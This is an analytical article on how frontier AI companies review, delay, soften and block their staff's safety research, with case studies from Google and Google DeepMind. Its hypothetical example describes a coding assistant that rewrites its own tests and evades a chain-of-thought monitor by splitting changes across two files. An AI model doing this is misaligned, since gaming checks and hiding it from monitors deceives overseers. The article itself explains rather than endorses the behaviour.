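# How AI companies review and restrict publication of their own safety research

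## What publication review is and why outsiders know little about it

Publication review is the internal process by which a company decides whether, when and in what form its staff may publish research. Many technology firms have some version of it. It is especially important at the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, because these developers also write much of the research on whether such models are safe. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta test models for dangerous abilities and study how models might escape human control. Legislators, academics and rival companies rely on what those staff publish.

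Publication review differs from peer review, in which outside scientists judge for a journal or conference whether a paper is sound. Publication review usually comes first. Its reviewers work for the author's employer and consider much besides soundness, so a paper with no errors can still fail.

Since 2020, researchers at several of these companies have complained that review stopped or weakened their work. The companies have often denied this or given other reasons. Settling these disputes requires some knowledge of what reviewers can ask for and what evidence their requests leave.

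### From draft to release

A hypothetical company sells an AI coding assistant. To catch the assistant cheating, the company runs a monitor, a second model that reads the assistant's chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts). A safety team finds that the monitor misses a lot of cheating and writes a paper about it. The paper's path through review, described below, is a composite. Companies order the steps differently, and at some of them one person may do two of the jobs.

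The team's manager reads the draft first. She can ask for another experiment or a narrower claim, or say that the team's time would be better spent on other work. A refusal at this stage may be just one remark in a weekly meeting.

The research lead is responsible for several teams and knows what the company has not yet released. He can ask the authors to delay publication until the next model ships, or to leave out a training method that the product will use. He may also want them to reconcile their numbers with another group's results, which they are not free to cite.

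Security staff consider what an attacker could do with the paper as soon as it is published. They can ask the authors to remove the exact prompts, describe an internal system only in general terms, or delay publication while engineers fix the monitor.

Lawyers then check the draft for user data, obligations to business partners, and sentences that a plaintiff could quote in court. They may leave the finding alone and cut only a remark that such a failure would break a law.

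Policy staff, who deal with governments, know which legislatures are debating rules on monitoring. They can ask the authors to drop a recommendation or add a paragraph on what the company is already doing about the problem. Communications staff tend to care about the title, abstract, product names, release date and who may talk to journalists.

Some of these steps are publicly documented. According to Business Recorder's *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), Google's 2020 rules required legal, policy and public relations teams to review certain topics, in addition to an existing check for trade secrets. Communications staff can also see writing other than papers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions that he shared that personal post with Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Sharing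 it doesn't necessarily mean he asked for permission, and he adds that he speaks only for himself.

### How good the reasons are

Reviewers can give seven reasons for restricting a paper: dangerous detail, unfixed vulnerabilities, privacy, trade secrets, legal liability, reputation, and commercial or political interest. A fair test of each is to ask who would be harmed if the paper were published unchanged, and how little text could be removed to prevent that harm.

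Restrictions on publication are easiest to justify for dangerous details. Tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological or chemical weapon produce material that nobody should circulate. Rohin Shah, who heads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that much of the information in such tests is hazardous and that many outside evaluators probably cannot protect it as well as Google can.

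Even the danger of releasing sensitive information justifies less secrecy than it first seems to. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a paper addressed to one of the field's main conferences, answers the objection that safety-sensitive work cannot be published at all by proposing confidential expert review. A small trusted group would examine the sensitive details before the public claim gains peer-reviewed standing, as already happens in classified peer review. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a fuller procedure, in which a committee decides on each restriction. The committee includes the principal investigator, a safety reviewer with no part in the study and an outside expert, although a company's own safety team may sometimes stand in for the outsider where the knowledge is proprietary. The dangerous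 content stays private, but the researchers publish the fact that a restriction exists, the basic reason for it and the names of the committee members. If someone contests the decision, a new committee reviews it, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the first ruling. Both schemes are proposals, and a company worried about leaks will find the outside expert the hardest part to accept, but they show that a company can withhold a passage and still disclose that it has done so.

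An unfixed vulnerability justifies delaying publication for a limited time. Software security has an established practice for this called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the maker, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Asking for six weeks to fix the hypothetical monitor is reasonable, but renewing that request four times looks more like a refusal to allow publication. The practice also works poorly when a weakness has no known fix, because the delay then has no clear end.

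Privacy is a strong reason to withhold information, but it applies narrowly because authors can remove names or report totals. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who build AI safety benchmarks, found that companies' internal safety evaluations often draw on user logs and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and that companies rarely document or share these practices. Privacy explains why companies withhold the logs, but not why they say so little about their methods. The study asks companies only for high-level descriptions, which would not expose any user.

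Trade secrets are an ordinary business concern, and some people also argue on safety grounds that the race between companies may be less frantic if methods for building stronger models spread slowly. Shah mentioned this argument but said he was fairly uncertain about it. The weakness of trade secrecy as a reason to withhold research is that it can cover so much. A person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings with outside evaluators told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The monitor's failure rate, for example, describes both how well a product works and how dangerous it may be.

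Restricting papers over legal liability protects the company. Lawyers can reasonably object when an engineer writes that a product breaks privacy law, because the engineer may be wrong and the sentence can still turn up in a lawsuit. But they can also object to plain measurements on the same ground. This works against the public, because a paper that measures a defect carries more legal risk when the defect may have hurt more people.

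Protecting a company's reputation is a poor reason to cut a true finding, though caution about what the company promises is respectable. Shah said that Google is "paranoid" about anything it says it is doing and asks whether it is ready to keep doing it, which makes its statements easier for him to trust. A reviewer who applies the same caution to a measured failure rate only hides the failure.

A company may withhold research for commercial or political reasons when publishing it would reveal no secret and create no danger but would help a competitor or embarrass the company in front of a government. Companies seldom admit this. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports one such charge, about OpenAI's economic research, along with OpenAI's reply that it had expanded that research. Few people would object to a company keeping a cheaper way to train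 models to itself, since it doesn't owe its rivals free engineering. But when a company withholds a safety technique, other companies' users go without a protection that already exists.

In practice the grounds overlap. Suppose the imaginary draft contains this sentence: "Our deployed monitor missed 31% of the runs in which the assistant rewrote its own tests, and 90% when it split the change across two files." After review it reads: "Monitors can miss some runs in which a coding assistant rewrites its own tests." A security reviewer can defend the edit because it hides the two-file trick from attackers, and a communications officer can defend it because it hides the product's failure rate from customers. Security alone would have required cutting only the second half of the sentence. The other changes, including the removal of "our deployed monitor" and the 31%, served the company's image,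 whatever reason the reviewer gave. This is easy to see with both versions in hand, but outsiders have only the published sentence, which doesn't show that anything was removed.

### Blocked, delayed, softened, redacted

A company that reviews a paper can restrict it in four ways. It can *block* the paper by never releasing it, or *delay* it by releasing it late, for example after an embargo, which is a fixed waiting period before a finished paper may come out. It can also *soften* the paper by making the wording milder or removing claims, or *redact* it by withholding passages. A company can do several of these to the same paper.

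Redactions, delays and softened wording differ greatly in how easily a reader can notice them. A redaction often leaves a black bar or a note. A delay is visible only to someone who knows when the authors finished the paper, and softened wording looks the same as a careful author's own wording.

The distinctions also help in interpreting a company's denials. In October 2025, Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* reported, citing two unnamed people, that Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) would have to put its work through additional review before publishing. heise online's *FAIR*, summarising the report, adds that Meta wanted the scientists to publish less because other companies could benefit, and gives a Meta spokesperson's reply: "we have not prevented researchers from publishing." A company could truthfully say this while delaying or softening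 many papers, because taken literally it is only a denial of blocking them.

Authors can censor themselves without a reviewer, by leaving out a result or never starting a project because they expect an objection. This leaves no record in drafts or emails, and the company can say in good faith that it blocked nothing. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 wrote in an open letter that the company's communications about the dismissals had left their former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI replied that the decisions had nothing to do with raising concerns or speaking out, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Neither statement establishes whether anyone has dropped a paper as a result.

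### Why the evidence is thin

When a company blocks a paper, outsiders have nothing to find. Medicine partly addresses this problem by having researchers enter clinical trials in a public registry before they begin, so outsiders can see when a trial has no published result. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that journals publishing technology research do not typically require registration, even for experiments on how a company's products affect health and well-being. It adds that journals routinely exempt industry research from needing approval by an institutional review board, the committee that vets studies on human subjects. Without a registry entry or a board's file, an abandoned study may leave no record outside the company.

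Many people who know how publication review works have signed contracts that limit what they can say. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids the signer to share confidential information, which would normally include an unreleased draft. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, and people often sign one when they leave. Refusing can be expensive. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company later.

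For current employees, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. Staff may report concerns to regulators, police or legislators without telling OpenAI first, and the policy prohibits retaliation against those who do so in good faith. According to its appendix for the European Union, the law may protect disclosure to the press or civil society groups only in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports have led to no appropriate action or when the danger is imminent. A researcher with a blocked paper might therefore be free to describe its safety findings to a regulator but not to show the paper to other scientists. She could also take the matter to the company's compliance team, but one possible outcome is a finding that the right people have already made, or are making, a "business or policy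 decision".

The remaining sources are former employees, many of whom left unhappily. In *Career Update*, Nicholas Carlini (2025) explained that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic partly because getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He believes that research on security flaws should be open by default and that papers should be free of publicity and legal hedging. He wrote that he might have seemed to be publishing without trouble, but that he had got his papers out only by forcing them through. He declined to give specifics. A grievance can motivate former employees to exaggerate, but it is a weak reason to ignore them, because contented employees have little reason to speak and much to lose. Giving up money to speak, as Kokotajlo says he did, is some evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still be mistaken about why a manager rejected a paper.

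The sources on publication review therefore vary a great deal in strength. From strongest to weakest, they are roughly these:

1. Drafts compared with published versions. The comparison fixes exactly what changed, whatever anyone remembers or wants. It does not settle who wanted the change, since authors revise for their own reasons too.
2. Internal documents such as review rules, emails and margin comments. These preserve the reasons people gave at the time, though whoever leaked them also chose what to leave behind.
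3. Court records. Courts can compel a company to hand over documents, and witnesses testify under oath, so the best of this material equals anything higher on the list. The average is lower, because a complaint contains one side's allegations and lawyers pick exhibits in order to win.
4. Signed first-person accounts, like Carlini's. Readers know who is speaking and can weigh his interests, but they often have to take the details on trust or do without them.
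5. Anonymous sources in the press, such as the two people behind Huang and Weinberg's report on Meta. The journalists know who they are and the reader does not.
6. Inference from gaps. A team goes quiet, or a promised sequel never appears. Review might be the cause, and so might a failed experiment or a reorganisation.

Weak evidence can become stronger when an independent source supports it. If two former employees describe the same rule without having discussed it with each other, their accounts together are stronger evidence than a leaked draft in which one adjective has changed.

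### Which companies publish their rules

Outsiders would have to guess less if companies published the rules their reviewers follow. As of late 2026, no frontier developer is known to have published such rules for staff research, though one may have done so without attracting notice. Some company documents sound more relevant than they are. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* covers what users may post of the text its models produce. In its *Voluntary commitments*, Anthropic says it shares "some of these research findings" about emergent risks on two of its teams' blogs, but "some" lets the company choose which ones.

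Whistleblowing policies are easier to find than rules for publication review. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Anthropic became the second major AI company to publish one, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the industry. AIWI calls OpenAI's 2026 revision, which grew from three pages to thirteen, the most comprehensive among frontier developers. The revision covers where an employee can take a concern but has no rules on what a reviewer may cut from a paper.

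Outside assessors now have clearer public terms for publishing their findings than employees do. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, has said publicly that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable," as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. No frontier developer is known to have made a comparable public promise to its own researchers.

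## Google's "sensitive topics" review, 2020 to 2023

Google did not publish the rules its reviewers followed in 2020. Outsiders know about them because employees described internal web pages, emails and drafts to Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters. Business Recorder carried their story on 23 December 2020, and Google declined to comment on it. Some of the papers in the story have since appeared in more than one version, so outsiders can check parts of it against published text.

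Most of the research concerned what Google called responsible AI, meaning work on bias, privacy and misinformation. It predates the current wave of papers on whether advanced models might escape human control, but the conflict was much the same, since employees had found fault with a kind of technology their employer was selling.

### What the policy required

Three Google employees told Reuters that the policy began in June 2020. It asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing any of several dozen topics. These included analysing faces, detecting sentiment, and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list also covered politically delicate subjects, such as China, Iran, Israel, religion and COVID-19, and industries including oil, insurance, telecoms, home security and self-driving vehicles. Other topics were location data,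 systems that recommend or personalise web content, and bias in Google's own services.

An internal page explained that "seemingly inoffensive projects" were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". That explanation combines the public's interests with Google's, as does the list of sensitive topics. Software that guesses someone's politics could do real harm, so an extra review before anyone builds it is sensible. But the list also included self-driving vehicles, home security and recommendations, all businesses that Google or its parent company, Alphabet, was in. The entry on bias in Google's services is the hardest to justify as being in the public's interest, because Google's staff could examine those services far more closely than any outsider.

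Eight current and former employees said the new process was in addition to Google's standard check for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. The standard check can wait until there is a draft, but the new policy applied earlier, when a researcher was still choosing what to study. The three comparisons below therefore cannot show any self-censorship the policy encouraged.

Reuters reported that Google officials also intervened late in some projects, but it did not specify whether each of the three papers had gone through the new process. The edits are therefore stronger evidence about publication review at Google in general than about the "sensitive topics" policy in particular. They are also weak evidence of how often reviewers intervened. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that its scientists had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Reuters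 found three with contested edits, but it could find only those that someone was willing to discuss.

### A paper on recommendation algorithms

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products each user sees. In the summer of 2020, researchers were close to publishing a paper on designing these systems around human values when a senior Google manager told them to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. One of the researchers later wrote to the reviewers that the authors had removed "all references to Google products". Reuters saw a draft that mentioned YouTube, which Google owns.

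The published text supports this. In the version of *What are you optimizing for?* released in 2020, Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell discuss Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and Yahoo by name, but not YouTube. They describe only one Google technology, an abusive-language classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that Twitter had tested as part of an effort to make conversations healthier.

On tone, the change was real but smaller than Reuters made it sound. The news story contrasted a draft full of "concerns" with a published version in which recommender systems "can promote" good things. The published sentence makes no such claim for the systems. It reports that earlier researchers had argued for giving recommender systems additional objectives, and each harm that Reuters quoted from the draft has a counterpart in the list of objectives:

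| Harm in the draft, as quoted by Reuters | Objective in the 2020 publication |
|---|---|
| "disinformation" | promoting accurate information |
| "discriminatory or otherwise unfair results" | fairness |
| "insufficient diversity of content" | diversity of content |
| "political polarization" | reducing polarisation |

The revision softened a statement that a technology may cause harm into a list of aims that a designer might adopt. A careful reader can still infer the harms from the aims. The list also includes reducing addiction, which Reuters did not mention.

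The rest of the paper is quite critical. It calls current practice "fundamentally reactive", because companies deal with problems one at a time and often after they have spread. It warns that a company which switches from optimising for clicks to optimising for time spent in its app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. It also criticises the process for favouring the moral views of the people who design the systems. The main loss for readers was that they could not tell that Google's own researchers had been writing about YouTube.

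Reuters noticed that the paper did not credit its Google authors and could not determine why. The July 2021 version, *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), lists two additional authors, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon. A footnote says earlier versions had withheld their names "by determination of their employer". The footnote gives no reason for the decision and doesn't name the employer, but together with the Reuters story it points to Google.

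### A remark about Google Translate

There is less evidence for the second set of edits. One anonymous source told Reuters that researchers had softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes in a December 2020 paper on understanding a foreign language, after company reviewers asked them to. Reuters did not name the paper or quote the original remark.

*ParsiNLU* (Khashabi, Cohan and colleagues, 2020) fits the date, the subject and a phrase that Reuters quoted from the published version, though the match is an inference. ParsiNLU is a collection of tests of how well software understands Persian. Three of the paper's many authors listed Google as their employer, and the paper has a footnote disclaimer that the authors' views are not attributable to the company they work for.

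One test is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers wrote some of the Persian examples from scratch and translated others from an English dataset with Google Translate. Persian speakers then had to "review and fix inaccurate translations", as Reuters put it. In the July 2021 version of the paper, the researchers report that about 66.4% of the translated items needed some correction, as did about 65.6% of a similar set of translated question pairs.

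Those numbers are more informative than a complaint about mistakes would have been. They show that the tool's output needed a lot of work, though they are not error rates, since an annotator may have changed a clumsy word in an otherwise accurate translation. If this is the right paper, and the figures were already in the December version, then reviewers softened a comment but left in the evidence for it. That would still be an odd request for a company to make of its scientists, but the change would not have misled anyone who read the methods section.

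### A paper on models that repeat their training data

The third paper bore most directly on safety, and its review produced the sharpest dispute. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that a language model can reproduce passages from its training text, including personal details. Many people had assumed that a model would not memorise individual passages if it was trained on a vast amount of text and saw most of it only a few times.

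The researchers tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on text from the public web. They generated 600,000 pieces of text with it and looked for passages that the model could predict unusually easily. Common phrases are easy for any model to predict, so the researchers compared GPT-2's predictions with other measures, such as a smaller model's predictions or how much an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the text. If GPT-2 confidently predicts a string of random characters that the program can barely compress, it has probably memorised the string. The researchers checked 1,800 of the most suspicious passages by hand, and OpenAI then searched its training data to confirm the matches. They found 604 memorised passages. Forty-six contained people's names outside news stories, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals.

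Larger models memorised more. In one experiment, the biggest version of GPT-2 reproduced every web address that appeared at least 33 times in a particular training document, while the smallest version, given the same prompt, reproduced none.

Publishing the paper took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, according to correspondence that Business Recorder described. A draft listed a page from a Harry Potter novel among the material that AI could reproduce, and explained how such output might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. The researchers removed the discussion of legal risks after review, and Google allowed publication.

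Two months later, *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) described an email that Google researcher Nicholas Carlini had sent to hundreds of colleagues on 8 February. Carlini called the lawyers' edits "deeply insidious". He wrote that the lawyers had required the authors to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". He said they had also required the deletion of references to Google technology, the finding that AI had leaked copyrighted content, and the words "breach" and "sensitive".

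Google disputed that its lawyers had tried to control the paper's tone. It said it had no problem with the subject, but had edited the paper thoroughly because some legal terms were used inaccurately.

Google's explanation fits some of these edits much better than others. "Breach" and "sensitive" have particular meanings in data-protection law, and a lawyer could fairly object to a computer scientist using them loosely. Whether a model's output infringes copyright is also a legal conclusion, which may depend on facts the researchers did not have. But "concerns" and "considerations" are not legal terms, and establishing that Harry Potter is under copyright does not require a lawyer. An edit confined to legal accuracy could have kept a plain statement that a model had reproduced a page of a copyrighted novel.

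The paper's June 2021 version seems to conflict with Carlini's email, but it is not evidence that he exaggerated. The abstract contains the word "worryingly", the conclusion refers to the "dangers of memorization", and "sensitive" appears many times. The paper also uses Gmail's autocomplete feature as an example of a model trained on private messages. However, this version came out four months after Carlini sent the email. He and his co-authors may have restored the language in the meantime, or the lawyers may have objected only to particular sentences.

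The June version did not restore the legal discussion. It has no section on copyright infringement or European privacy law, and it does not mention Harry Potter. It does contain facts relevant to copyright. Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to continue one passage of source code word for word for 1,450 lines, and they note that the model almost always left out the authorship notices when it reproduced code. In the introduction they challenge a claim, from a submission to the US patent office about intellectual property and AI, that copying from any one work is "likely to be, at most, *de minimis*", a legal term for too slight to matter. A specialist can see the legal implications, but a general reader would probably think the paper is only about privacy.

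As far as anyone can tell from the published text, the review left the central measurements intact. It removed the explanation of who might have a legal claim against a company that trained such a model, as Google itself was doing.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

The best-known case at Google involved Timnit Gebru, who led a 12-person AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they and others co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the risks of large language models, including harm to marginalised groups and the environmental cost of training. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper, as Fortune (2020) reported, and by early December she had left the company.

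Gebru says that Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish, while Google says that it accepted her resignation. In an email to staff that leaked to the newsletter Platformer, Dean wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone he had consulted about the paper and what they had said. He wrote that she had otherwise offered to agree on a date to leave. Google treated that as a resignation and ended her employment at once. Even in Google's version, her demand for details of the paper's review was the immediate cause of her departure.

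Google gave procedural and scholarly reasons for its decision about the paper. In the same leaked email, Dean complained that the authors had given reviewers one day when the rules required two weeks. He also objected that the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing work under way to reduce them. At a staff meeting in February 2021, he criticized the environmental section more specifically, saying it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better statistics and Google's own efforts to cut emissions. Gebru defended the citation and told Dastin and Dave that it looked bad for Google to be so defensive about a paper that its peer institutions had cited widely.

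If Dean was right about the figure, the authors had a serious error to fix, but an error in one citation wouldn't explain why they had to withdraw the whole paper. Conferences normally let authors revise an accepted paper before the final version, and a missing reference is easy to add. Google could answer that its reviewers had only a day's notice and no time to negotiate changes before the submission deadline. That is a fair answer for that day, but less so for the weeks that followed.

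The scholarly complaint is also an unusual ground for publication review, because a conference's peer reviewers ordinarily judge whether a paper covers the relevant literature. An employer can hold its staff to a higher standard than a conference does, but it would need to apply that standard to papers that praise its technology as well.

Gebru accused Google of reviewing her work differently because of her identity, and of marginalising employees from underrepresented groups. Nearly 2,700 employees signed an open letter supporting her. Their signatures show how widely colleagues distrusted the decision, though most of them cannot have seen the exchange between Gebru and her reviewers. Google's own records held better evidence of whether it enforced the two-week rule evenly, such as how many other papers reached reviewers with a day's notice and how many of those it approved anyway.

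Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review. News of the policy and of Gebru's departure came out in the same month, but a manager with ordinary authority over publications could have made the same demand without the policy, so the case is not evidence of how the policy worked.

The paper appeared online in January 2021 with no Google affiliation and with "Shmargaret Shmitchell" listed among its authors. Mitchell said through a lawyer that the company had ordered her name removed. As with the recommender paper, Google could have its employees' names taken off but could not prevent publication.

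### Mitchell's dismissal and the promised reforms

In February 2021, after an investigation, Google fired Mitchell for moving electronic files outside the company. Mitchell said on Twitter that she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about the "problematic firing of Dr. Gebru".

Mitchell's explanation of her motive is compatible with Google's account of what she did, so they mostly disagree about whether her reasons justified it. Many employers would discipline someone for copying internal files, whatever the purpose. But an employee who believes that her company has mistreated a colleague will usually find the proof on the company's computers. Mitchell had also criticised publication review openly before she lost her job, telling Reuters in December that if Google stopped researchers from publishing suitable work on grounds out of line with good peer review, it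 had "a serious problem of censorship". Nobody has produced evidence that this remark led to her dismissal, but the timing makes it harder for her former colleagues to feel sure that it played no part.

On 19 February Google's research executives promised changes at a staff meeting. Reuters heard an hour-long recording, and two sources confirmed its content. Dean conceded that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told staff that they needed to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

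Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, made the most concrete promise. She said that a questionnaire for assessing each project's risk and guiding its authors through review would be in general use by the end of June, and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Teams were already trying out the questionnaire. Google also put Marian Croak, an engineering vice president, in charge of ten teams working on subjects such as bias in algorithms, and planned to hire consultants to assess racial equity in the AI organisation.

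A questionnaire could have fixed the confusion Dean admitted to, because researchers who know early which projects need extra review are less likely to face a surprise just before a deadline. It would not have addressed Carlini's complaint about how much a lawyer could change once review had begun. The reported promises did not limit the edits a reviewer could demand, require a written reason for them, or let authors appeal to someone outside the chain of command. Google is not known to have published the questionnaire or the clarified rules, so outsiders cannot tell how much changed.

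### El Mhamdi's resignation

At least one researcher thought the problem persisted despite Google's promises. El Mahdi El Mhamdi was a professor at École Polytechnique in France who also worked part time for Google. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that he had written a paper warning of security and privacy risks in the largest AI models, and that Google's reviewers had asked for substantial changes. He refused, released the paper through his university, and resigned from Google in 2023, citing research censorship as one reason.

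The description fits *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), by El Mhamdi and several colleagues, which argues that accuracy and security conflict. A very accurate model seems to need to memorise a great deal of what people have written, including rare and personal material, which it can then leak. The training text may also contain posts from fake accounts created to manipulate the model. A developer can guard against both dangers by giving less weight to unusual data, but honest people differ a lot, so the model then learns less about many of them. The paper draws on mathematical results about the limits of any such compromise.

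If that argument holds, careful engineering cannot make a large model both highly accurate and reliably secure, which would be unwelcome news for any company building products on such models. The claim is also strong enough that an honest reviewer might have wanted it narrowed. The reviewers' comments are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they objected to the mathematics or to its commercial implications. El Mhamdi released the paper without making the changes, so the published text offers little help. A later version cites a news story about ethical lapses at Google, a study comparing the technology industry's influence on universities with that of tobacco companies, and "Stochastic Parrots". These citations show how freely he and his co-authors could write outside Google's review, but not what Google had asked them to remove.

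El Mhamdi's university post gave him a way to publish that most of Google's researchers lacked. "Stochastic Parrots" and the recommender paper also had authors outside the company. If all of a paper's authors had been full-time Google employees, a refusal could have prevented publication, and the public might never have heard of the paper.

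## Google DeepMind's embargoes and a security researcher's departure

In April 2023, the month the New York Times reported El Mhamdi's resignation, Google merged its Google Brain research group with DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, had a practical reason to share less than its predecessors. Eight Google researchers had published a neural network design called the Transformer in 2017. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, and Google was now racing to catch up.

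On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Other outlets' accounts of the story match in outline but differ on some details.

### The reported rules

Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, adds that researchers needed several approvals before publishing. The most specific rule was a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. None of these accounts explains how the company decided which papers were strategic.

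The accounts also disagree about how rigid the embargo was. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes a six-month wait for any content the company considered strategic. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that papers sometimes waited up to six months and that DeepMind did not allow others to be published at all. Authors can plan around a fixed wait, such as by aiming for a later conference. If a manager decides how long each paper waits, authors have a reason to accept cuts in return for an earlier date.

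DeepMind did not dispute that its rules had changed. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the company said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. In the Investing.com summary, DeepMind also spoke of balancing research against strategic and competitive interests, which comes close to confirming the scientists' explanation. What the scientists told the newspaper is still the only source for the length of the embargo and the extra approvals.

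One current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now. A six-month head start on that design could be worth a great deal, and keeping it private would not deprive anyone of a safety warning. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would so readily release another project as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. But the reported embargo applied to generative AI, and a protein model does not compete with ChatGPT, though the stricter vetting may have covered more research than the embargo did.

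### Unflattering results and rivals' flaws

Three former scientists made a more serious allegation to the Financial Times, that DeepMind was reluctant to release studies showing Gemini, its main family of models, to be weaker than rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4. ITdaily goes further, reporting that researchers could not publish comparisons unfavorable to Gemini. A reluctant company might only ask extra questions or request milder wording, without blocking papers. The accounts don't name any papers, so outsiders cannot compare drafts with published versions as they could for some of Google's 2020 papers.

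DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily reports that the company blocked some papers about vulnerabilities in other developers' systems to avoid appearing "hostile".

Competition alone doesn't easily explain this, since a paper on a flaw in ChatGPT would embarrass OpenAI. Google may fear that if its researchers publish attacks on ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers might retaliate by publishing attacks on Gemini. When a company holds back papers on flaws in both its own models and its competitors', the public knows less about the weaknesses of all of them.

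Coordinated disclosure can justify delaying a paper about a rival's vulnerability, but not blocking it permanently. Rivals can also cooperate on such work, as OpenAI did when it helped confirm the 2020 results on GPT-2. The outlets that summarised the Financial Times story reported only DeepMind's general defence of its policy, not any specific answer it may have given about vulnerability papers.

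### Carlini's letter

Carlini published his letter about leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic on 5 March 2025, four weeks before the story appeared. It was a shortened version of a document he had sent to colleagues. When he joined Google Brain in 2018, he considered it by far the best place to do research in the open. He no longer believed that DeepMind's leadership supported the security and privacy research he wanted to do, though he praised his colleagues and day-to-day managers.

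Carlini argues that security research should be open by default because the field still has much to learn and little time to learn it. This allows exceptions, such as delaying a paper until an engineer fixes a vulnerability, but the reviewer has the burden of proving that a paper should wait. An embargo on a whole category of papers shifts that burden to the author.

His other principle is that scientists should write papers for other scientists and leave out publicity and legal hedging. This matches his 2021 complaint about the lawyers' edits. The Financial Times story was mainly about delayed and blocked papers, but a company that published every paper on time could still violate this principle by softening them.

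Carlini had published a lot at Google, but he wrote that he had done so only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He did not explain whether this meant arguing with reviewers, appealing to senior managers or releasing papers without approval. If he was right, his list of publications makes DeepMind look more permissive than it was, since a junior researcher facing the same obstacles might have given up. But his success shows that a determined author could publish security research, and he mentioned no paper he had failed to publish.

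Carlini gave his colleagues more detail and suggested ways to improve the process, but he saw no "compelling public interest" in describing his internal complaints publicly. Leaving them out makes the letter less useful as evidence. Outsiders who rely on DeepMind's research had good reason to want an example of what reviewers had changed or held up.

The letter is good evidence that getting approval became harder for Carlini, who had been through the process for seven years and signed his name to the claim. It cannot show which rules were responsible or how many colleagues had the same trouble. He also wrote that the difficulty had grown over several years, which suggests that the rules reported in April 2025 came late in a longer period of tightening. The newspaper's story only partly corroborates the letter, because Carlini may have been one of its seven sources, or those sources may have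 read his letter.

He joked about leaving an "otherwise-fantastic job" over something "mildly annoying", but he also wrote that he could no longer work effectively on what he considered most important. He was joining a competitor, and the letter partly served to justify that choice. He expected Anthropic to keep its training and product work private but publish its safety research, because he thought safety should not be a competitive advantage. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to people at the company but had not yet worked there. He acknowledged that he had received special treatment and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. Anthropic's promises to him, a well-known researcher, do not show how its reviewers treat others.

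### Whether safety papers count as "strategic"

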